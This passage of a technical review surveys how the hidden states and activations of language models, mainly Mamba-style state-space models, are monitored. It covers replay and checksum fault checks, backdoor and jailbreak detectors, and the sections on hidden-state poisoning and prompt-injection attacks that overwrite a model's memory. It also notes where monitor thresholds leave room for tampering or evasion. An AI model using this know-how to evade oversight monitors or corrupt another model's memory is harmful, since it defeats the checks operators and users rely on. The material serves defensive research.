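Before training, the state-space layers already gave better estimates of y and z than the transformers, which gradually narrowed the gap. The state-space models also predicted x slightly better at every size. Networks tended to predict better when the decoders could read y and z from them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.76 for nonlinear decoders and 0.56 for linear ones. When the noise variance rose from 0 to 0.1, the state-space models' error grew by a larger percentage than the transformers' but remained lower.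 Ostrow and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to redundancy in the state-space layer, which compresses the data into too few dimensions. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025), a one-layer transformer learning a nonlinear system again uses attention to reconstruct the state.

Takens's theorem doesn't apply directly to text, because words are discrete and a chatbot usually picks them partly at random. The experiments do show that a recurrent state can contain quantities that never appear in the input. To find those quantities, Ostrow and colleagues trained decoders, which they could do only because they had simulated the system and knew the true values of y and z.

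### Replaying the recurrence

A program can copy the hidden state from the chip's memory, so an operator does not need to estimate it. The difference between this copy and a second computation of the state from the same tokens is a residual.

The operator can compute this residual by replaying the whole text from the start, or by applying a single update to the stored state before each token and comparing the result with the stored state after that token. The second method is much like a parity relation. Suppose a flipped bit adds 1 to a state entry with a decay factor of 0.9, and the layer's inputs stay the same.

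| Tokens since the error | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, replay from the start | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Residual, one update at a time | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checking single updates shows which token's update went wrong, but a monitor that skips that token misses the error. A full replay gives the monitor more time to detect it. Damaged weights cause a lasting residual in both kinds of check. For example, if the running model multiplies an entry by 0.8 instead of 0.9 while the entry stays near 10, every single-update check is off by about 1. The replay must use a clean copy of the weights. If both runs load the same damaged file, their results match perfectly, like the readings of the two Mach meters on NASA's F-8, which drew air through the same openings.

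If the system has saved the state along the way, the operator can replay part of a text instead of all of it. Saving the state of recurrent layers takes little storage, since a state of 80,000 numbers at 16 bits each is 160 kilobytes.

Researchers use the same comparison to locate damage in a model and to check on companies that run models for others. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, 2025) compares a model's hidden states and activations with those of a clean reference model to locate corrupted weights. *TOPLOC* (2025) compresses the activations more than a thousandfold so that an outside party can check them by rerunning the model, without storing them in full.

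### When a replay is not exact

In exact arithmetic, the residual of a healthy model would be zero. But computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result, and graphics chips often change that order between runs. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) studies a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. When the same program ran twice, only 30% of positions matched exactly. One software routine for attention caused the differences, and every position matched when that routine was turned off.

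The number of requests that a chip handles together can also change the order of operations. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab removed this dependence and got 1,000 identical outputs from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter transformer. But in a test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needed reproducible results cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%. DeepSeek has since written reproducible routines for its newest models and reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that they lose very little speed. The method in Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) instead records how the original run was set up and repeats its rounding errors exactly, even on different NVIDIA chips, as long as the software avoids operations whose order varies from run to run.

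These results come mostly from transformers. Recurrent models add a complication, because they usually process a prompt in parallel but generate an answer one token at a time. A replay that processes the whole text in parallel will round differently from the original run.

If exact agreement is impractical, the operator needs a threshold above the rounding noise. The noise is small enough that a lot can still be detected. The replay method in *DiFR* (2025) detects almost perfectly whether a provider has secretly compressed a model's weights to 4 bits. It needs 300 output tokens if it compares only the text, and two if it compares compressed activations. But any tolerance also leaves room for tampering. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), which compares stored weights rather than states, a threshold that allowed for legitimate differences between software versions detected tampering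 only when it affected at least 0.2% of the weights.

### Memory errors in state-space models and transformers

Evidence on hardware errors in recurrent language models is thin, and the published experiments damage the weights rather than the hidden state. *COBRA* (Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) searched for the bits whose corruption does the most harm. Flipping one bit in a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model reduced its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 74.64% to 0%. Mamba's most sensitive parameters were those that determine A, which the model uses at every token. Mamba-2 models needed four to nine flipped bits for severe damage, and Hymba, a small hybrid, needed two. These are worst cases that an attacker would look for, and a stray particle would rarely hit such a bit.

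In *Is Mamba Reliable for Medical Imaging?*, Saber Latibari, Nazari and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in an image classifier rather than a language model. On one set of tissue images, average accuracy fell from 89.72% to 81.73% after one flip and to 32.32% after 16. It fell to 19.57% when all 16 flips were in the state-space parts, and to 36.74% when they were all in the final classification layer.

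An error in the state occurs once and then fades, unlike a damaged weight, which affects every token. The closest evidence on damage to stored memory comes from a transformer, Qwen3-8B. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) studied the cached keys and values of a system prompt, which a server calculates once and reuses for every user. They flipped a single bit in one cached value and counted how many correct answers changed and how many became wrong. The table gives the results for a flip that changes the value by between a quarter and a half.

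| Task | Answers changed | Answers made wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

The damage harmed the model's answers only on the 11% of trivia questions that the undamaged model sometimes got wrong in 16 attempts. The wrong answers looked like the model's ordinary mistakes, so a monitor that reads only the text would have little chance of recognizing the cause.

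Checking the memory itself was much easier. When Yamamoto and Matsuura's software stores a block of the cache, it calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit in the block. It recalculates the checksum before each use. In their earlier experiments, the method caught all 120 injected errors without a false alarm and hardly slowed the server. The check needs no tolerance for rounding because a stored block should never change.

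The same method should work for a recurrent state that a server saves after reading a system prompt. Damage to that state would reach every user who starts from it, although it would fade within each conversation as fast as the layers forget. During generation, the state changes at every token, so a checksum can detect damage between updates but can't show whether the update itself was correct.

### Errors in the computation

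Chips can also miscalculate without any sign of it. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while it was training Gemini. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines trained the same transformer, and the healthy one's results overwrote the other's after every attention or feed-forward block, so errors could not build up. Healthy machines produced identical results, so any difference within a pair was an error.

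Twelve of the 15 machines produced errors in this test. On average, one in 35 values in the attention layers' output was wrong on the worst machine, and one in 15 billion on another. The errors often came in bursts separated by long error-free stretches, so an occasional check could easily miss them.

Checking row sums can detect errors in a matrix multiplication with less computation than repeating it on a second machine. If C = AB, the row sums of C must equal A multiplied by the row sums of B. For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. The product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which also sum to 41 and 93. If an error turns the 22 into 26, the first row sums to 45 instead of 41, leaving a residual of 4. For large matrices, the check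 takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for the multiplication.

Rounding makes the residual slightly different from zero, and the usual formula for the threshold breaks down at low precision. The formula is valid only if the number of terms in each sum, multiplied by the relative rounding error, is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 terms, Ma and colleagues calculate that this product is 0.0005 in 32-bit numbers but 32 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models. They therefore ran the check at 32 bits rather than in bfloat16, where it raised false alarms on healthy machines. At 32 bits, it flagged errors frequently on only one of the 15 faulty machines. They suggest that many errors were too small to distinguish from rounding or occurred outside the matrix multiplications. The check may also have made some errors rarer by changing the load on the chips.

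*Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) sets the threshold from measurements instead. Khosla ran 20,000 error-free multiplications of random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in bfloat16, collected about 80 million row residuals, and fitted a distribution to the largest ones. The threshold chosen from this distribution should produce one false alarm per million multiplications. At that rate, a model that needs 200 such multiplications to read a 4,096-token prompt would trigger a false alarm on about one prompt in 5,000.

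With this threshold, the check caught 304 of 400 flips (76%) in the bits that set a number's order of magnitude, short of the 90% goal Khosla had set beforehand. It caught none of 600 flips in the lowest bits, which changed values by roughly 0.4% to 3%. The check must treat an infinite residual as an alarm. Khosla's analysis at first counted such residuals as missed errors, which understated detection by up to 14 percentage points in some tests.

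In a state-space model, this check covers the large matrix multiplications before and after the recurrence, but not Mamba's state update, which multiplies each entry by its own factor. The check should extend easily to Mamba-2, where all entries in a head decay by the same factor. Their sum therefore follows the same recurrence, so a program could update it separately and compare it with the actual sum of the entries. Rounding would again limit how small an error the check could catch.

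### Reading a state and interpreting it

Replays and checksums can detect a faulty chip, a corrupted cache or altered weights, but not a false or dangerous answer that the model computed correctly. They also can't detect the attacks described by Le Mercier and colleagues, which use ordinary input text to overwrite Mamba's memory.

The tank owner knows what a litre of water is but can't see the volume. The operator has the opposite problem, because all 80,000 numbers in a layer's state are visible but have no units. None of them is labelled "the instruction to leave out the client's name", and that instruction may be spread over thousands of entries. The hidden quantity is therefore the meaning of the state, for which the network's equations contain no formula.

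Liu and colleagues define two prompts as having the same meaning if the model assigns the same probabilities to every possible continuation. An operator could apply this definition without labels, for example by running the model with and without the contract instruction and comparing the probabilities to test whether the instruction still has any effect. But the definition covers only how likely each continuation is, and the most likely one may be false.

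Some questions about memory can be studied without hand labeling, because the input text shows what the state should have kept. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues used auto-encoders to study which kinds of words and sequences state-space models tend to forget. Training a probe to recognize truth or safety in the state is harder, because someone or something other than the model must first judge each example.

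An operator without such judgments can build a statistical model of the states that occur in ordinary use and look for departures from it. An alarm may then mean only that the conditions are unfamiliar, as with monitors that engineers train on recordings of healthy equipment.

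## Learned models of normal and unsafe hidden-state movement, since 2018

Monitors of what a language model writes have to learn from either recordings of ordinary use or labelled examples of harm or error. This work began with recurrent networks for speech and handwriting, but most later monitors for language models run on transformers.

### A map of the states in a speech recognizer

*DeepCruiser* (2018) treated each input to a recurrent network as a path through its hidden states, and used a simplified map of such paths to guide software testing. In 2019, Du, Xie and colleagues used a similar map in *DeepStellar* to detect attacks on a running network. They studied two versions of Mozilla's speech recognizer DeepSpeech and two small networks that read handwritten digits. All four were LSTMs or GRUs, older recurrent designs in which learned gates control what the state keeps.

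They built the map for a speech recognizer in four steps:

1. Run 193,284 training recordings through the network and save every hidden state. In one version of DeepSpeech, each state has 4,096 numbers.
2. Find the few directions in which the states vary most, and describe each state by its position along them.
3. Divide each direction into equal intervals, which gives a grid of cells.
4. Count how often the state moves from each cell to each other cell, and turn the counts into probabilities.

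The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next cell depends only on the current one. The grid has three directions with ten intervals each, giving 1,000 cells. The recorded hidden states fell in 595 of them and made 13,643 different moves.

A monitor could score each move by its rarity. A move with a probability of one in four would score −ln(0.25) = 1.4, and one with a probability of one in 1,000 would score 6.9, so a CUSUM could add up the scores. Du and colleagues didn't use the probabilities this way. Their detector compares the set of cells that an input visits, X, with the set that a reference input visits, Y:

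similarity = (cells in both X and Y) / (cells in X or Y)

If two inputs each visit four cells and have three in common, the similarity is 3/5. A second version counts moves between cells instead of the cells visited.

The attacks are recordings with slight added noise. People still hear the original sentence, but the network transcribes a command the attacker chose. To get a reference, the detector passes the transcript to a speech synthesizer and feeds the resulting clear recording back into the network. If the transcript is right, the two recordings should move the hidden state through mostly the same cells.

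The table shows how the choice of grid affected the speech results. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal input, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Directions × intervals | Cells visited in training | AUROC, cells | AUROC, moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 26 | 49.8% | 67.7% |
| 2 × 20 | 325 | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| 3 × 10 | 595 | 89.3% | 85.2% |
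| 3 × 20 | 3,811 | 85.3% | 50.0% |
| 6 × 20 | 1,373,236 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Most inputs share most cells on a coarse grid, but on a very fine one even two readings of the same sentence may share hardly any. The best AUROC was 97% for handwritten digits and 89% for the recordings. The paper's introduction wrongly describes these figures as the shares of attacks detected, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate. The 89% is the best of 26 results on the same recordings, so a fresh test would probably give a lower figure.

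In *Marble*, Du, Li and colleagues (2020) built a probabilistic model of LSTMs and GRUs trained on three natural-language datasets. They used it to measure the networks' robustness rather than to raise alarms.

### Predicting the next activation vector

In a recurrent network, the hidden state is the network's memory. Papers on transformers often use the same term for the vector that a layer computes for a single token. "Activation vector" is a clearer name for this, because a transformer's record of the text is in its stored keys and values.

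Malone (2026), in *observer*, applied the engineers' idea of a prediction residual to these vectors. The software reads one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, and does the following after each token:

1. It multiplies the activation vector by a fixed random matrix, which reduces several thousand numbers to 64. The result is z(t).
2. It fits a matrix A to the last few vectors, so that z(t−1)A is as close as possible to z(t). Statisticians call this a vector autoregression.
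3. It uses A to predict the newest vector, which it left out of the fit.

The score combines two measures of the prediction error:

score = 0.7 × |ẑ − z| / [(|ẑ| + |z|)/2] + 0.3 × (1 − cos θ)

Here ẑ is the prediction, z is the actual vector and θ is the angle between them. A perfect prediction scores 0. If the two vectors have the same length but are at right angles, the score is 0.7 × 1.41 + 0.3 = 1.29.

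The software fits the 4,096 entries of the matrix A to at most seven transitions, so the data determine very little of A. The prediction is always a weighted mixture of the last few vectors, so anything new in the next vector counts as an error, whether it comes from a fault or a change of subject.

Malone tested the software on one prompt, which asked for a common misconception about how aeroplanes fly and its correction. The highest scores came at paragraph and section breaks, with a peak of 1.13 at the start of the heading "Debunking". The average score was between 0.70 and 0.78. For vectors of equal length, that corresponds to a prediction 50 to 56 degrees off, so the prediction was poor even for ordinary text. The test included no labelled failures, so it gave no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Malone states that the score measures instability and is not a proven detector of false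 claims.

The software also shrank the activation vector whenever a smoothed version of the score passed a threshold. The strongest setting, which multiplied the vector by 0.4, intervened at 81% of tokens, compared with 55% to 58% for the two milder settings. Malone attributes this to feedback, in which the interventions made the vectors harder to predict and so triggered more interventions. The average scores therefore also reflect the effects of the interventions on the model.

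Refitting A at every token can also hide a lasting fault, because A comes to fit the faulty behavior. A model stuck in a short repetition loop becomes easy to predict, so its score should fall. Malone's software separately tracks how many dimensions the recent vectors occupy, since a drop might be an early sign of repetition.

The residual would have a clearer meaning in a recurrent model. Suppose an entry of Mamba's state holds 1, the new input adds nothing to it, and the decay factor is either 0.99 or 0.30. A predictor that expects no change is off by 0.01 in the first case and 0.70 in the second, so a large residual would mark a token that overwrites memory. Other monitors check for such corruption directly. Malone has not tried using the residual this way, and lists Mamba among the models that the software could support only with extra work.

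### Movement from layer to layer

While a transformer processes a single token, its activation vector changes from layer to layer. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, monitor this movement through the network rather than movement over time. They look only at the last token of the prompt, so the monitor decides before the model writes anything. For each layer they compute

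d = (vector after the next layer) − (vector after this layer)

s = |(d − μ) / σ|

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each entry of d over 200 clean prompts. Dividing by σ gives more weight to entries that hardly vary in normal use. A shift of 0.5 counts as 5 if σ is 0.1, but only as 0.25 if σ is 2. The monitor then combines the scores of all layers into one number, accounting for correlations between them. The threshold is the score that 10% of the clean prompts exceed.

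The main test used backdoors, which are behaviours that someone trains a model to show when the prompt contains a trigger. It covered seven ways of planting a backdoor, two unwanted behaviours and four models.

| Model | Triggered prompts missed | Clean prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 15.7% |

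The last two rows each leave out one case in which the model misbehaved even on clean prompts. With those cases included, the monitor's miss rates were 9.4% and 6.8%. In separate tests on models without backdoors, it flagged every text instruction that an attacker had hidden in an email or a coding question. It also flagged 62% to 100% of role-play prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. False-alarm rates in these tests ranged from 13% to 22%.

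All these rates exceed the 10% target. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to the small calibration set. Another possible cause is that they leave out each clean prompt when they recompute the last step of its score, but apparently not when they compute μ and σ. This would make clean prompts from the calibration set look slightly more normal than new ones. Whatever the cause, a false-alarm rate of 15% would be hard to tolerate. If one request in 1,000 contains an attack, there would be about 150 false alarms for every attack.

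The 200 clean prompts must also come from the same kind of use as the prompts being monitored. Min and colleagues found that a threshold set on general instructions did not work for email or coding questions. Similarly, a model of the C-130 aircraft at one speed and altitude raised false alarms at another. Min and colleagues add that detecting false statements would need a different score, one that responds to greater scatter instead of a consistent shift.

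### Errors in a chain of reasoning

In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) look for the first wrong step in a written solution. They average the activation vectors within each step, which turns the solution into a path with one point per step. They measure how far each point lies from the correct steps, how fast the path moves, and how sharply it changes speed or direction.

On a line, a path through 1, 2, 3 and 7 has speeds of 1, 1 and 4. Its acceleration is 0 at the third point and 3 at the fourth. The method doesn't predict the next point, but the acceleration equals the error of predicting that the path will continue in a straight line at the same speed.

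Alvarez and Baheri built two detectors. The "teacher" centres each solution on the average of its correct steps, so it can be used only when the correct steps are already known. Its purpose is to show how much information the vectors contain. The "student" is a small recurrent network that learns to imitate the teacher from the vectors alone. It reads the solution forwards and backwards, so it can run only after the model has finished writing. The table gives AUROC in percent on two sets of mathematical solutions and two sets of factual answers.

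| Test set | Teacher | Student | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench (mathematics) | 91.0 | 75.0 | 67.8 |
| PRM800K (mathematics) | 98.5 | 99.8 | 91.3 |
| HaluEval (facts) | 94.0 | 88.4 | 78.6 |
| TruthfulQA (facts) | 96.0 | 96.5 | 90.0 |

On ProcessBench, the student identified the exact first error in only 34% of solutions, compared with 46% for a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about each word. The paper gives no false-alarm rates.

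The student also failed on models it wasn't trained on. When it was trained on Qwen, Llama or Mistral and tested on another of the three, its AUROC ranged from 33% to 59%, sometimes worse than chance. The teacher's AUROC was at least 90% in every combination, and Alvarez and Baheri conclude that the signal itself carries over between models.

Part of the teacher's success may come from the labels. Suppose a solution has four correct steps followed by an error, and the 16 numbers that describe each step are pure noise. Each correct step lies closer to the average of the correct steps because it is included in that average. Its expected squared distance from the average is 0.75 times the noise variance in each dimension, compared with 1.25 times for the wrong step. Ranking steps by distance would then give an AUROC of about 84%, even though nothing about the error is unusual.

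### Probes trained on harmful requests

A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. It needs labelled examples, but it costs almost nothing to run. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended it with terms that capture combinations of entries:

score = w₀ + w·z + Σ λ(u·z)² + Σ λ(u·z)³ + …

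The vector z is the average over all tokens of the prompt, and w₀ + w·z is the ordinary linear probe. Each later term projects z onto a learned direction u, raises the result to a power and multiplies it by a learned weight λ. With u = (1, 1), for example, the squared projection includes the product of z's first two entries, so the score can respond to the two occurring together. Each sum has 64 such directions, and the full classifier goes up to the fifth power.

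The monitor first computes the linear part and converts it to a probability of harm. It computes the squared terms only if that probability falls between two limits. With limits of 20% and 80%, for example, it stops at 3% or 95% but continues at 60%.

Training used WildGuardMix, a set of about 87,000 prompts labelled harmful or harmless, many of them written to mislead a classifier. The table gives F1 scores in percent. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

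| Model | Linear probe, validation set | Linear probe, test set | Polynomial, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.83 | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95.77 | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.10 | 83.24 | 84.48 |

The extra terms added at most 1.35 points. The linear probe scored 10 to 12 points lower on the official test set than on validation prompts from the same pool as the training prompts. Better training data may therefore matter more than a more complex formula. F1 doesn't give the false-alarm rate, and it depends on the share of harmful prompts in the test set.

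Companies can also use a probe that takes little computation to decide which requests need a closer look. Oldfield and colleagues cite 2025 work from Anthropic in which a request goes to a separate language model only when the probe is uncertain, and they report that this greatly reduces computation.

### Forecasting harm within an answer

A harmless-looking prompt can still lead to a harmful answer. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that reads one activation vector per token while the model writes. Its training labels mark a token as dangerous if harmful text begins within a fixed number of tokens after it. Three linear scores then feed into one:

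g(t) = f(t) − αc(t) + βr(t)

The score f(t) estimates whether harm is about to begin. The score c(t) measures evidence of a safe or calming reply, and is included because a supportive answer to someone in distress can contain alarming words. The score r(t) measures how the current vector differs from a summary of the prompt. Training makes r(t) higher for unsafe answers than for safe answers to the same prompt. The constants α and β set the weights.

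To reduce noise, the monitor smooths the result:

m(t) = 0.3g(t) + 0.7m(t−1)

If g jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, m rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76 over the next four tokens. Unlike a CUSUM, which keeps accumulating, m cannot exceed 1 however long the harm continues, so it would never reach a threshold of 1.2.

With Qwen3-8B, the monitor's AUROC was 71% on a set of unsafe dialogues and 86% on a set of harmful advice. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate safety model with 4 billion parameters, scored 68% and 82%, and the confidence intervals overlap. The monitor's main advantage was speed, as it lengthened response times by 2.3%, compared with 79% for the safety model. These AUROC figures use the score at the end of each answer, so they measure how well the monitor recognizes harm and don't show whether it can forecast it.

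Two other tests did use alarms while the model was writing. The threshold allowed alarms on at most 10% of safe answers in the calibration data. At this threshold, the monitor raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 64% of the harmful requests in one test set and 68% in the other. With Gemma 4, the figures were 47% and 74%. Both sets contain only harmful requests, so the tests don't measure the false-alarm rate on new data.

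A high AUROC doesn't guarantee few false alarms. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a probe on a robot-control model to recognize the steps just before a failure. When part of the camera image was blocked, the probe had an AUROC of 97% within the failed episodes. With a clear image, it still raised an average of 3.3 separate warnings per episode. Some of these may have been justified, since the robot failed 43 of 100 such episodes in the main test. But an episode has many steps, so even a small error rate per step can produce several false alarms. When the camera image jittered instead of being blocked, the AUROC fell to 69%.

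### Information that some models do not expose

A probe can work only if the activation vectors contain the information it is meant to detect. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured this for one target, the model's error in predicting each next token. Carmichael uses "observability" to mean how well a linear probe on a middle layer ranks tokens by prediction error, beyond what the model's own confidence reveals. This differs from Kalman's use of the term, which concerns whether a system's outputs determine its state.

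Much of the correlation between a probe's score and a model's prediction error comes from the model's confidence. In GPT-2, the correlation was 0.51, but it fell to 0.29 after Carmichael controlled for confidence and the length of the activation vector. Across 14 models, these controls removed an average of 60% of the correlation. An operator can calculate confidence from the output probabilities without reading any activations.

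The remaining correlation differed sharply between models. In Pythia, a family of research transformers trained with a common recipe, three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads ended with a correlation of about 0.10, below the level that Carmichael treats as detectable. Six other configurations had correlations of 0.21 to 0.38. In one of the three weak runs, the signal was present early in training and then faded, even as the model's predictions improved. Architecture is only part of the explanation, because the correlation also differs between Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have the same width and the same number of layers and heads.

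Where the signal remained, a probe that flagged 20% of cases caught about one in eight of the confident errors that a confidence monitor missed. These results concern prediction errors, and harmful requests might still be clearly detectable in a model whose prediction errors are not.

### Thresholds on new data and new models

Probes for harmful requests can transfer between models better than the reasoning detector did, if one model is trained from the other. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each. One was trained on a stronger model's reasoning, and the other was the developer's chat version.

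The training set, XSTest, pairs safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as questions about killing a computer process and killing a person. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between the base model and its successor, but the AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 2.7 percentage points. A probe measures only one direction, so changes at right angles to it don't affect the score. A 30-degree rotation still leaves cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the classes along the old direction, and the probes usually kept more than that.

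Ranking prompts well is not enough for an alarm, which also needs a threshold. On OR-Bench, a different collection of prompts, the base-model probes with their default threshold flagged

- 59% to 81% of toxic prompts,
- 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sound harmful, and
- 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions, which came from a third collection.

The same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign but alarming prompts when applied to the models that had learned from a stronger one. The false-alarm rate can therefore rise even when the AUROC hardly changes.

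Tsatsos also set the threshold to catch 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest. On OR-Bench, that threshold caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts, because they scored lower. For example, suppose safe prompts score 0 on average and unsafe ones score 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 0.72 catches 90% of the unsafe prompts. If every score in a new dataset is 2 points lower, the same threshold catches only 24%, although the AUROC is still 92%.

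An operator can re-estimate the false-alarm rate by scoring a sample of harmless requests from the new setting. Estimating how many harmful requests the monitor misses is harder, because it requires labelled examples of harm from that setting. Attackers who know how a monitor works may also be able to evade it by optimizing their inputs or training a model against it.

### Recurrent, hybrid and looped models

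The LSTMs and GRUs tested were recurrent networks, but they were small or were not built to write text. The error rates for next-vector prediction, layer-to-layer movement, reasoning steps and probes come from transformers, so they are not evidence of how well the same monitors work on Mamba or a hybrid such as Kimi K3.

Recurrent and hybrid language models also pass an activation vector from layer to layer, so an operator could attach most of these monitors to that vector with few changes. The monitors would still need new calibration, and Carmichael's results are a reason to check first whether the vector contains the information the monitors need.

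Probing the recurrent state raises two further problems. First, a linear probe needs 80,000 weights for a layer with 80,000 numbers in its state, but XSTest has only 450 prompts to learn them from. Second, the probe's score changes with time because it is a weighted sum of the state's entries, and the contribution of an early instruction shrinks as fast as those entries do. If they decay by a factor of 0.99 per token, a score of 4 due entirely to a harmful instruction would fall below a threshold of 1 after 138 tokens. A monitor that checks only at the end of a long text could therefore miss a harmful instruction that the model has already acted on.

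Looped models pass a token's vector through the same layers several times before choosing the next token, so some of their reasoning happens in steps that never appear as text. A monitor could compare the vectors from successive passes. If the change normally halves with each pass, the eighth pass changes the vector by less than 1% as much as the first, and a change that stayed large would stand out. Whether that indicates a fault would need testing, because the vector might also take longer to settle on a hard question.

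## Corrupted memory in state-space language models and the monitors built to catch it, since 2023

A recurrent model can lose an instruction without any attack, because its memory fades at every token. In Mamba, the text determines how fast the memory fades, so a hostile passage in a document can speed up the loss. In January 2026, Le Mercier and colleagues named this kind of attack hidden-state poisoning. Two monitors appeared the same year. CLASP screens a document before the main model reads it, and SpectralGuard tracks how fast the model's memory fades.

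Both are meant for attacks on a running model, but attackers can also interfere during training. Slutzky's *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned* shows that specially chosen training examples can stop a state-space model from generalizing, even when every example is correctly labeled.

### How text can overwrite the state

When a token produces a large step size, Mamba multiplies the old state by a small factor and gives the new input a large weight. Le Mercier and colleagues work out how many such tokens it takes for new input to dominate. Suppose that for every token in some set, each entry of the state keeps at most a fraction ρ of its value. After L of these tokens, the old state h has shrunk to at most ρᴸ|h|. If the last token adds a contribution of size m, that contribution is larger than what remains of the old state once

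L > ln(|h|/m) / ln(1/ρ)

If the old state is ten times as large as m, two tokens are enough when ρ is 0.3, and 22 when ρ is 0.9.

This condition is much weaker than erasure. After two tokens at 0.3, 9% of the old state is left, or 0.9m, which is almost as large as the new contribution. Every factor in Mamba is below 1, so a long enough stretch of ordinary text also meets the condition. An attack differs only in needing fewer tokens. In Mamba-2, one small factor clears a whole head, but the attacker has to produce small factors in many heads at the same time.

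Le Mercier and colleagues also examined the first layer's state directly. After the model read their most effective six-token string, the state pointed in almost the same direction as when the model had read only that string, with a cosine of 0.997. Two vectors with that cosine can still differ by about 8% of their length, so some trace of the earlier text may have survived.

### What Mamba could still recall

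To measure the effect on answers, Le Mercier and colleagues gave models the abstract of a recent research paper, then one of seven short phrases based on known prompt injections, then up to six other abstracts. The prompt ended with true-or-false questions about the first abstract. The test had 240 questions about 120 abstracts, and the prompts came in four versions, with or without a warning at the start and with or without a reminder at the end.

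Without any phrase, Mamba-2.8B answered 61.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaged over the four versions, five of the seven phrases lowered its accuracy by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points, and the other two lowered it by less than 2. For prompts with neither a warning nor a reminder, Le Mercier and colleagues report an average drop of 62% in a skill score that subtracts the effect of guessing. This corresponds to a drop of 7.6 percentage points in accuracy.

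Neither comparison with a transformer isolates recurrence as the cause of the difference. Pythia-2.8B has the same size and training data as Mamba-2.8B, but it never scored above 53% without a phrase, so its accuracy had almost no room to fall. SmolLM3-3B answered at least 99% of the questions correctly under every phrase, but unlike Mamba, it had been trained to follow instructions.

The meaning of a phrase seems to matter less than its form. Among 108 further phrases tried on Mamba, the most harmful lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. A phrase of the same form but the opposite meaning, that the model had kept the text, lowered it by 5.4 points. With 240 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference between the two could be due to chance. If form matters more, text written without hostile intent can also damage the memory, and a monitor that checks for such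 intent will miss it.

### Mamba-2 and the hybrids

Mamba-2-2.7B's accuracy was only 56% without a phrase and ranged from 53% to 63% across the seven phrases. Of 95 other phrases, 37 brought it below 50%. These drops are also modest, since the model started just 6 points above guessing.

The seven phrases barely affected Jamba-1.7-Mini, a hybrid model. It failed the retrieval test only after reading an optimized string that contained a special end-of-document marker. Le Mercier and colleagues report that this marker also disrupted Pythia, which has no recurrent layers, so it may also have harmed Jamba through its attention layers.

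Nemotron-3-Nano has 23 Mamba-2 layers and six attention layers. It scored 95% without a phrase and at least as well with six of the seven phrases. The seventh reduced its accuracy to 84% but was one of the two that hardly affected Mamba, so it is doubtful that this phrase works the same way in both models.

The clearest evidence against Jamba comes from a test of prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions that the user did not write. Le Mercier and colleagues compared injected instructions alone with injected instructions that followed a distracting passage of the kind used in memory attacks. The table gives the attack success score in percent.

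| Model | Instruction alone | After a distracting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.7-Mini (hybrid) | 49.0 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (transformer) | 40.3 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (transformer) | 27.2 | 16.5 |

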